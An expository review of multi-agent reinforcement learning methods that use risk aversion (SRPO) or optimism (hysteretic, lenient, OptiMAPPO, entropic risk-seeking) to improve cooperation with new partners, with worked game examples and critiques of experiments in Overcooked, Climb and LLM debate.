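
In a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium, cautious players mostly abandon the joint plan, because each doubts that the other will join. In other games, the same doubt can make players do more. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) proves this for some simple games. Its method, strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO), uses the equilibrium to train agents for partner generalisation, which means cooperating well with partners they have never trained with.

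### Free-riding

Qu and colleagues consider games in which all players get the same reward R but each pays for its own effort:

payoff of player i = R(a₁, …, a_N) − cᵢ(aᵢ).

In one example from the SRPO paper, two players can each do a job. A player who does it loses 0.4, and both receive 1 if at least one of them does it. A player who expects the other to do the job is better off not doing it. Leaving the job to the other player is free-riding, and its degree is the difference between the two players' average losses from doing the job.

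Suppose both players choose with logit noise of ε = 0.2 and neither is cautious. In one equilibrium, one player does the job 88% of the time and the other 20%. The worker's average payoff is 0.55 and the free-rider's is 0.83. The pair does well, averaging 0.69, because they rarely both do a job that needs only one of them. But when players change partners, two free-riders from different pairs can meet, and they get only 0.27 each because 65% of the time nobody does the job. Players matched at random from many such pairs average 0.57.

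With caution set to τ = 1, both players do the job 61% of the time, and each averages 0.60 with any partner who learned the same way. Caution therefore lowers the average for the original pair by 0.09 and raises it among strangers by 0.03.

### Two robots that push too little

Free-riding is an extreme case of a common problem in which self-interested players contribute too little because each bears the whole burden of its effort but shares the benefit.

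Qu and colleagues illustrate this with two robots that push an object towards a target at distance 1. If the robots push with forces a₁ and a₂, each loses ½(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² for missing the target and ½aᵢ² for its own effort. A robot that expects its partner to push with force m does best to push with (1 − m)/2. If neither is cautious, both settle at 1/3. Pushing slightly harder would then reduce a robot's loss from missing the target by as much as it increased its loss from effort, so neither changes. The partner's loss would fall by the same amount without any extra effort on its part, so both would be better off if each pushed with a force of 0.4.

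With noise of ε = 1, each robot's force has a variance of ½. A cautious robot also plans for an adversary that shifts the partner's force, subject to the same Kullback–Leibler penalty as in entropic risk. In equilibrium, each robot's mean force is 1/(3 − τ/2).

| Caution τ | Each robot's mean force | Force it plans for from its partner | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −0.861 |
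| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | −0.853 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −0.850 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.855 |
| near 2 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.875 |

At τ = 1, each robot plans as if its partner will push half as hard as it actually does, and the best response to that underestimate happens to be the force that is best for both. Above about τ = 1.7, the robots push so hard that they are worse off than without risk aversion. At τ = 2 and above, the adversary can make the expected loss infinite.

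The first theorem extends part of this to any number of players, if the shared reward is a concave quadratic function of their total contribution and effort has a quadratic cost. The expected shared reward then rises with τ, up to a limit like the 2 in the example. This is the reward before private costs are subtracted, so the players' payoffs can still fall. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a similar effect in experiments, where its own equilibrium for cautious players often raised payoffs.

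Qu and colleagues call this a "free-lunch" theorem because robustness usually lowers performance. In this example, however, the benefit depends on noise, which itself lowers the robots' payoffs. For other noise levels, the mean force is 1/(3 − τε/2), so caution has no effect without noise, because the adversary cannot shift a partner whose force never varies. The noise lowers each robot's average payoff by 0.75ε, while caution raises it by at most 0.011. The cautious robots therefore do better than a pair that is neither noisy nor cautious only if ε is below about 0.015, and getting the full gain at such low noise requires a τ of about 67 or more. A designer who controls both robots' rewards can more simply train each robot on the sum of their payoffs, which leads directly to a force of 0.4.

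The result depends on the robots' efforts being substitutes. If one pushes less, extra force from the other becomes more valuable, so a robot that is pessimistic about its partner has reason to work harder. In the joint plan, joining is worthless if the partner is absent, so the same pessimism favors staying out, which is also why the most cautious agents in Gonzales and colleagues' Stag Hunt settled for hares. Some researchers propose risk-seeking objectives for teams that face this problem.

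### Equal effort is not always more effort

The second theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions, a symmetric shared reward and the same costs for both players. It states that no equilibrium has a degree of free-riding above δ if

τ > C/δ²,

where C depends on the payoffs, the noise and the number of actions. As τ grows, each player's objective approaches its worst case over everything the partner might do. The noise term gives that worst-case objective a single best policy, which is the same for both players because the game is symmetric. Both players' policies must then be close to it, and so close to each other.

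The theorem gives the right direction but a very loose threshold. In the shared-job game, the free-riding equilibria disappear at about τ = 0.83, but the formula requires a τ above 1,200 just to rule out a cost difference of 0.1.

Players can also avoid free-riding by both doing nothing. The joint plan belongs to this class of games. The shared reward is 35 if both players join and 5 otherwise, and a player who joins loses 25. Very cautious players almost never join, so their degree of free-riding is zero even though neither contributes.

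### A fictitious partner for every agent

SRPO turns the adversary into a second policy that learns alongside the agent. This fictitious partner takes the place of the real one in training. The two policies have these objectives:

- agent: maximise return(πᵢ, p) + ε × entropy(πᵢ)
- fictitious partner: minimise return(πᵢ, p) + (1/τ) KL(p, π₋ᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the agent's policy, p is the fictitious partner's policy, and π₋ᵢ is the real partner's current policy. The entropy term adds the noise.

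Qu and colleagues build SRPO on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the single-agent algorithm that MAPPO extends. In independent PPO (IPPO), the ordinary multi-agent version, each agent plays with its real partners and applies PPO to its own experience. In SRPO, the agent plays a batch of episodes with its fictitious partner, and then PPO updates the two policies in opposite directions. The real partner does not play in these episodes and affects the agent only through the penalty, which pulls the fictitious partner back towards the real partner's current policy.

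The fictitious partner roughly doubles the training time for the same amount of experience. For larger groups, Qu and colleagues train one policy that all agents share and one adversary policy, which controls a randomly chosen agent in each batch of episodes. This reduces computation but also changes the threat, because only one teammate is adversarial at a time.

Like other adversarial methods for teams, SRPO has to limit its adversary, and it uses the penalty to do so. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the partner has one action that yields −1 whatever the agent does. An unrestricted adversary always chooses that action, so the agent learns nothing. They require the adversary's policy to be a best response to some policy the agent could have. The agent in the example then learns to play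 its two actions with equal probability, which guarantees it 0.5 on average.

*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) restricts the adversary in another way, by letting it choose only among partners produced by a fixed generative model of cooperative play. The adversary searches for partners that do well with copies of themselves but badly with the agent. In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained this way cooperated better with people than agents from five earlier methods.

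SRPO's penalty is easier to add to existing code but protects less against sabotage. If the real partner is idle even occasionally, the fictitious partner can be idle much more often, which is useful practice for work that either agent could do.

Qu and colleagues prove that gradient steps like SRPO's converge to the equilibrium in two-player matrix games, under a condition on the noise, the level of caution and the payoffs. With five actions per player and the settings they used in Overcooked (τ = 10 and ε = 0.1), the condition fails whatever the payoffs are, so the evidence for SRPO comes from its experiments.

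### Overcooked, Tag and a robot warehouse

Qu and colleagues made a small version of Overcooked in which two agents carry onions to a pot on a 5-by-5 grid. Both receive a reward of 1 when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one. Each loses 0.2 for every move and 2 for a collision. The researchers trained 30 pairs with each method, then tested agents from different pairs together.

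In all 30 IPPO runs, one agent avoided moving and left the work to its partner. Two such agents from different runs did badly together. Both SRPO agents carried onions, and they earned higher returns than IPPO agents with both familiar and unfamiliar partners. SRPO agents still learned to free-ride when τ was small, but larger values prevented this and worked well across several orders of magnitude. Increasing the entropy bonus without adding caution did not solve the problem.

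The idle agents may not have been acting in their own interest. A delivered onion earns each agent a reward of 11, enough to offset the penalty for 55 moves, and the grid is only five squares wide. One agent may have learned to stand still early in training to avoid the collision penalty, before it learned how much reward carrying onions could bring. If so, SRPO helped the agents escape a poor policy learned early in training, rather than changing an equilibrium as the theorems describe.

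In Tag, two chasers share a reward for catching a runner. SRPO lost a little performance in training but did much better than IPPO when paired with an unfamiliar chaser or facing an unfamiliar runner. Qu and colleagues point out that Tag lacks the structure their first theorem requires, so they did not expect risk aversion to come without some loss of performance there.

In the warehouse task, robots trained in groups of four to deliver shelves without colliding. SRPO matched IPPO at that size. As the number of robots increased, IPPO's delivery rate fell quickly because of collisions. With ten robots, SRPO did considerably better, whether all ten shared a policy or half used one from another training run.

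The results were less clear-cut in a reduced version of Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Both methods did worse with unfamiliar partners, though SRPO's drop was smaller. Qu and colleagues used τ = 0.01 there, a thousandth of the value in Overcooked, so the right amount of caution varies widely between tasks. Caution also gives an agent no information about which hinting convention a stranger uses.

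### Language models that debate

The last experiment trained pairs of language models to solve grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset by debate. Each model first answers alone, then revises its answer in two further rounds after reading both models' previous answers. An SRPO agent trains with a fictitious partner that tries to mislead it.

Qu and colleagues trained four Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters and then paired models that had not trained together. The table shows how often both models ended with the correct answer.

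| Pair (billions of parameters) | IPPO | SRPO | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.3% | 62.1% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 and 3 | 64.9% | 68.4% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.5% | 87.2% | 2.7 |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.2% | 61.5% | 4.3 |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.0% | 84.8% | 13.8 |
| 3 and 4 | 70.6% | 73.2% | 2.7 |

When one model was right and the other wrong after the first round, SRPO pairs more often ended with both right and less often with both wrong. They seem to have been harder to mislead, better at persuading, or both. A second test isolated one model's robustness by pairing it with a small Llama model that had no debate training. In that test, the Qwen models' own accuracy was 1.7 to 8.5 points higher after SRPO training than after IPPO training.

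Each model had only one training run per method, and the published confidence intervals cover only repeated evaluations of those runs. Under IPPO, the largest model reached 84.5% with the smallest partner but only 70.6% with a partner six times that size. A weak model that copies its partner's answer could explain this, as could an unlucky training run. The 13.8-point gain may therefore be due as much to one poor IPPO run as to SRPO. Qu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. It also has no penalty for effort, so it tests resistance to bad partners but not free-riding.

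### Training with many partners instead

Population-based training is the more common way to help an agent generalise to new partners. The designer creates a varied set of partners, then trains the agent to maximise its average return across them. Qu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of computation and that designing the population depends on guesswork.

Qu and colleagues compared SRPO with fictitious co-play, a method Strouse and colleagues introduced in 2021. It trains an agent with partners taken from separate self-play runs, together with copies saved earlier in training to represent less skilled players. In the small Overcooked game, Qu and colleagues used 30 partners, three copies from each of ten runs. The resulting agent did much worse than SRPO. The partners had all learned similar behaviour, so the agent learned to free-ride on them.

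In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in another version of Overcooked. Their self-play agents spent about 80% of their task actions fetching onions and loading pots, and almost never served soup. Agents trained with them as partners almost never loaded onions, even when a new partner needed them to. PopGen instead has a language model describe distinct styles of play and write a program for each one. The table shows team rewards with four scripted partners that no method had trained with.

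| Training partners | Average over the four partners | With the worst partner |
|---|---|---|
| PopGen | 121 | 31 |
| CoMeDi (partners with incompatible conventions) | 86 | 11 |
| Self-play agents | 63 | 0 |
| Fictitious co-play | 41 | 0 |
| MEP (partners rewarded for acting differently) | 34 | 2 |

PopGen got these results with four partners, while fictitious co-play used twelve. But the worst-partner score had a standard deviation of 45 over five runs, so PopGen did not reliably protect against a bad match.

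The best recent evidence from experiments with people comes from *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Its method, CECP, varies the kitchen as well as the partner. Six self-play agents learn in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, and a new agent then trains with them and their earlier versions. The new agent also learns to predict the next state, which requires anticipating what its partner will do. Removing this prediction task clearly lowered its performance with unfamiliar partners.

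In tests with 73 people in two standard kitchens, CECP earned a higher average return than five other methods, including fictitious co-play, MEP and CoMeDi. CECP had never trained in those kitchens, while four of the other methods had. The participants also rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating.

Greater variety among the partners does not seem to explain this success. CECP's population was slightly less diverse than fictitious co-play's and much less diverse than CoMeDi's, by Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently the partners act. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues built the most diverse Overcooked population they had measured and found that it made coordination with new partners worse. They conclude that a population helps when the agent learns from it to work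 out what its partner is doing.

Qu and colleagues showed that SRPO beats a population of near-identical partners, which is a weak baseline by 2026 standards. They did not test SRPO with people or against the newer population methods. However, SRPO needs far less preparation. Its Overcooked agents trained for 2 million steps with no partner pool, while each CECP agent needed 3 billion steps, although CECP's kitchens were larger and more varied.

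PopGen overlaps with SRPO in that it trains its agent more often with the partners it does worst with, which moves the objective from the average towards the worst case. These difficult partners come from a pool, whereas SRPO prepares an agent for harmful variations on the partner it already has.

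## Optimistic learning: when a team needs to seek risk

SRPO makes agents pessimistic about their partners, which can stop them from attempting a task like the joint plan. Some researchers argue that agents should be optimistic instead, at least while the team is learning.

Suppose two agents are learning the joint plan together, and each currently joins with probability 0.7. Joining has an expected return of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, well below the safe 5. A risk-neutral agent therefore joins less often, which makes the plan less attractive to its partner. Soon neither joins, and neither finds out that its partner could have become reliable. The 30% failure rate came from both agents exploring, and it would have disappeared if both had kept joining. If they had persisted for 100 games at an average return of 1, each would have lost 400 relative to playing safe, then recovered it over 80 successful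 games.

A risk-seeking agent, which maximises entropic value with a positive β, can avoid this trap. At β = 0.2, it values the plan at about 8.2, so it keeps joining. It will join if its partner joins more than 37% of the time, while a risk-neutral agent needs more than 83%.

### The stag hunt and the Climb game

The joint-plan game is a version of the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. "Both join" is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, because it gives each player more than any other equilibrium. "Both play safe" is the risk-dominant equilibrium, which in a symmetric game with two actions means that the safe action does better against a partner who is equally likely to take either action. Here the safe action returns 5, while joining averages −5. Agents that start by choosing at random therefore tend to learn the risk-dominant equilibrium. A risk-seeking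 agent with β above about 0.135 prefers to join even when its partner chooses at random.

A closely related problem is relative overgeneralisation, in which agents settle on an inferior joint action because their individual actions in it earn more, on average, with partners who are still exploring. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, note that it requires at least three actions per agent. That is true when all agents share the same reward, but two actions are enough in the joint-plan game because an agent that plays safe keeps its 5 even if its partner fails alone. If both agents received the sum of their payoffs, each would get −15 when only one joined, and joining would be better whenever the partner joined more than 42% of the time.

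The Climb game, which Claus and Boutilier introduced in 1998, has the problem even though both agents receive the same reward. The table shows the reward for each pair of actions and the first agent's average reward for each action when its partner chooses at random.

| First agent's action | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
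| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best joint action is for both agents to play *a*, but *a* has the worst average reward. Both agents first move towards *c*. Once both mostly play *c*, one agent does better by switching to *b*, and then the other does too. They settle on *b* with a reward of 7 and stay there, because an agent that tries *a* alone gets −30.

More random exploration does not solve this, because it also makes the partner's behaviour more random. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran the Climb game with MAPPO and two methods designed to improve exploration. All three ended with an average reward of 7 per step.

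### Distributed, hysteretic and lenient learning

The earliest remedies changed how Q-learning responds to bad results. In distributed Q-learning, which Lauer and Riedmiller proposed in 2000, an agent raises its estimate of an action's value when a result is better than expected and ignores worse results. The estimate for action a in the Climb game therefore reaches 11 and stays there. The method finds the best joint action when rewards and transitions are deterministic.

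Hysteretic Q-learning, proposed by Matignon and colleagues in 2007, uses worse results but gives them less weight. If δ is the difference between the new result and the current estimate, the update is

Q ← Q + αδ if δ ≥ 0, and Q ← Q + α′δ if δ < 0, with α′ < α.

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that equal rates give ordinary Q-learning, while α = 1 and α′ = 0 give distributed Q-learning. If the partner joins with probability 0.7 and α′ is a tenth of α, the estimate for joining settles around 8.8, where the frequent small increases balance the rarer, larger decreases. This is close to the entropic value at β = 0.2, so the unequal learning rates amount to a preference for risk.

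Lenient learning makes the optimism temporary. Potter and De Jong first used the idea in evolutionary algorithms, according to *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017). In Wei and Luke's version, each action has a temperature that falls every time the agent uses it. At a high temperature, the agent usually ignores results that are worse than its estimate. With the default settings for one-step games, it accepts about 2% of these results at first and 95% after using the action 1,000 times. By then, the partner has probably stopped exploring, and the average is a better guide.

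Wei and Luke compared these methods over 10,000 runs per game, with settings tuned for each. The table shows how often both agents learned the best policy.

| Game | Ordinary Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 17% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climb, one random reward | 18% | 28% | 75% | 99% |
| Climb, all rewards random | 18% | 39% | 26% | 90% |
| Random transitions | 53% | 23% | 27% | 73% |

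In the second row, "both play b" pays 14 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean is still 7, but an agent that remembers only the best result values it at 14, above the 11 for "both play a". In the last game, each action can lead to the same good state if the partner cooperates, but with different probabilities. An agent that is always optimistic cannot tell these actions apart, and both distributed and hysteretic learning did worse than ordinary Q-learning in this game.

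Optimism can also cause trouble in neural networks, which already tend to overestimate action values. Zhao and colleagues found that, in two Overcooked tasks, the most optimistic version of hysteretic deep Q-learning had the highest value estimates and the worst performance. Their alternative, OptiMAPPO, changes MAPPO's policy update. When an action turns out worse than average, OptiMAPPO treats its advantage as zero, so the result does not make the agent less likely to repeat the action.

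When both agents join with probability 0.7, each averages 2.2 per game. Joining earns 1.2 below this average and playing safe earns 2.8 above it, so MAPPO moves towards playing safe. OptiMAPPO gives each failure an advantage of zero and each success an advantage of 7.8. Joining then has an average advantage of about 5.5, so the agents move towards joining. In the Climb game, OptiMAPPO reached the maximum reward of 11 per step. It outperformed the other methods on 13 of 19 tasks, including simulated robots and Overcooked, and matched them on the rest. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that random rewards can still mislead it and leave that case for future work.

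### Turning the adversary into a helper

These methods work by ignoring or discounting bad news, but they do not specify an objective that the agents are maximising. In *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues derive one from the theorem that represents risk aversion as a game against an adversary. They replace the adversary with a helper who changes the agents' action probabilities to raise their return and pays a penalty for doing so. For a team with joint policy π, the optimistic value is

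V(s) = max over π̂ of E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ − (1/β) KL(π̂, π) ) ],

where the helper's policy π̂ chooses the actions and the divergence is measured in the state reached at step t. With a partner who joins 70% of the time and β = 0.2, the helper raises that probability to 99.9%. The expected return becomes 9.97, and subtracting the penalty of 1.75 gives 8.2, as before.

The value also has a simple recursion:

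V(s) = (1/β) log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

The exponential applies to the agents' actions, while the next state s′ is averaged over as usual. By this definition, the team is optimistic about its members and risk-neutral about the environment.

To improve the policy, the agents follow the gradient

∇V(s₀) = 1/(β(1 − γ)) × Σₛ d̂(s) Σₐ π(a|s) exp(βA(s, a)) ∇log π(a|s).

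Here d̂(s) is how often the team would visit state s if the helper chose the actions, and A is the advantage, Q − V. The last factor is the direction that increases the probability of action a. As β approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient. At β = 0.2, a successful joint plan gets about 400 times the weight of a failed one.

Like the entropic adversary, the helper cannot choose actions that have zero probability under the agents' policies, so once every policy is deterministic, the optimistic value equals the ordinary return. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a deterministic joint policy is a stationary point of their objective exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Optimism therefore doesn't create new deterministic equilibria or eliminate bad ones. "Both play safe" is still an equilibrium, and whether the agents avoid it depends on where they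 start and how they learn.

### Learning without seeing the partner's action

The formulas above use the joint action, but each agent in the decentralised algorithm observes only its own action, the reward and the state. It therefore averages the exponential value over whatever the others happen to do. After each step, it moves its estimate for its own action towards

(1/β) exp(βr) Z(s′)^γ, where Z(s) = exp(βV(s)).

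(The printed recursion for Z omits a factor of β. Taken literally, this adds the same constant to every step's reward, which doesn't affect the choice of actions unless the actions can change how long an episode lasts.)

Zhang and colleagues prove that averaging these targets gives the right value if transitions are deterministic. With random transitions, the algorithm averages the exponential of the next state's value when it should take the exponential of the average. That makes it risk-seeking about the environment as well.

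Suppose both agents always join, but the equipment fails 30% of the time. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the plan is worth 1 and the agents should play safe. The decentralised algorithm would learn a value of about 8.2, ignoring discounting, because an agent that sees only a success or a failure can't tell whether its partner or the equipment was responsible. The agents would keep attempting the plan, and because persistence doesn't make equipment more reliable, as it can a partner, they would keep losing an average of 4 per game compared with playing safe.

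In *Disentangling Sources of Risk for Distributional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2022) explain that DRIMA uses separate risk levels for teammates and the environment because only teammates can adapt to help the team. DRIMA can separate these risks because its agents share information during training.

### A grid and a ball-balancing table

Zhang and colleagues' first experiment used a small grid in which one agent controlled the horizontal position and the other the vertical. The best position was next to squares with a penalty of −10, so a stray move by either agent could incur that penalty. Another position had a lower reward but was safer if the partner made a mistake. Risk-neutral agents mostly settled in the safer position, and optimistic agents in the better one. The researchers designed the grid to show relative overgeneralisation and calculated the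 values exactly, so this result confirms the mechanism but doesn't test learning from experience.

In the second experiment, two agents tilted a table together to keep a ball in the middle. They learned from samples, with ten random seeds per method.

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic, β = 0.04 | 169.2 | 1.6 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.01 | 168.6 | 2.0 |
| Optimistic, β = 0.003 | 168.1 | 2.5 |
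| Hysteretic Q-learning | 167.9 | 2.0 |
| Ordinary Q-learning | 167.1 | 4.1 |

The best optimistic version scored only 1.3% higher than ordinary Q-learning. If the standard deviations describe variation between seeds, its lead over each of the other two methods is about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be chance, especially since it was the best of three settings. The means rise steadily with β, and the optimistic runs varied less than those of ordinary Q-learning, but one bad run out of ten could account for much of that difference in spread. The evidence that optimism helps is much stronger in the Climb game and in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

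### Does this contradict SRPO?

SRPO's results suggest that caution about partners improves cooperation, while the results above suggest that optimism does. This is partly because the games differ. An agent that is pessimistic about its partner has a reason to avoid the joint plan, but in the SRPO paper's shared-job game, it has a reason to do the work itself. The table shows how reliable a partner has to be before an agent joins the plan or leaves the job to the partner. The entropic parameter is 0.2 in the joint plan and 5 in the shared job, where payoffs are much smaller.

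| Agent | Joins the plan if the partner joins at least | Leaves the job if the partner does it at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 99.6% of the time | 96% of the time |
| Risk-neutral | 83% | 60% |
| Risk-seeking | 37% | 13% |

The risk-seeking agent is the best partner in the first game and the worst in the second, where it leaves the work to a teammate that rarely does it.

Optimism may also make more sense while partners are still learning together, because a partner's current mistakes are then a poor guide to how it will behave later. A stranger with a fixed policy will not improve, so if it joins 70% of the time, the agent should treat it like the unreliable equipment and play safe. Some methods accordingly use risk-seeking to explore. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives all agents the same risk-seeking level so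 that they are optimistic together, and *Learning Adaptable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Multi-Agent General-Sum Games* (2023) adds a risk-seeking exploration bonus for agents with different rewards.

Optimism can fail even during learning if only one agent is optimistic. In *Can Good Learners Always Compensate for Poor Learners?*, Sullivan, Panait and colleagues (2005) paired an early lenient learner with an ordinary one in a version of the Climb game with one random reward. Two lenient learners found the best joint action in 998 of 1,000 runs, two ordinary learners in 469, and a mixed pair in only about one. In an example run, the ordinary learner soon settled on action c, and the lenient one eventually had to follow. Wei and Luke's later lenient learner had the same weakness in the original Climb game, where its success rate fell from 99.99% to 0.27% when it was paired with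 an ordinary Q-learner with default settings.

But neither the type of game nor the timing fully explains the results in Overcooked. In one kitchen, Zhao and colleagues found that only one agent delivered soup under an ordinary method, while OptiMAPPO's agents took turns by moving in a circle. Qu and colleagues used a cautious objective to get idle agents working. The games differed, since Qu and colleagues penalized agents for moving and Zhao and colleagues' agents shared a reward. Still, opposite changes to the objective corrected a similar failure during training. Perhaps either change can help agents abandon a poor policy learned early.

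A direct test would train one algorithm in both a stag hunt and a shared-job game, at risk levels from cautious to risk-seeking. Each agent would play with its training partner and with strangers trained at every risk level. If the algorithm learned whole return distributions, the agents could also change their risk level after training. If timing matters more than payoffs, agents that trained optimistically and then became cautious should do best with strangers in both games. If payoffs matter more, optimistic agents should do best in the stag hunt and cautious agents in the shared-job game, whether they adopt that risk level during or after training. A third game, with the stag hunt's payoffs but with failures caused by equipment, would measure how much optimistic agents lose when persistence can't help.
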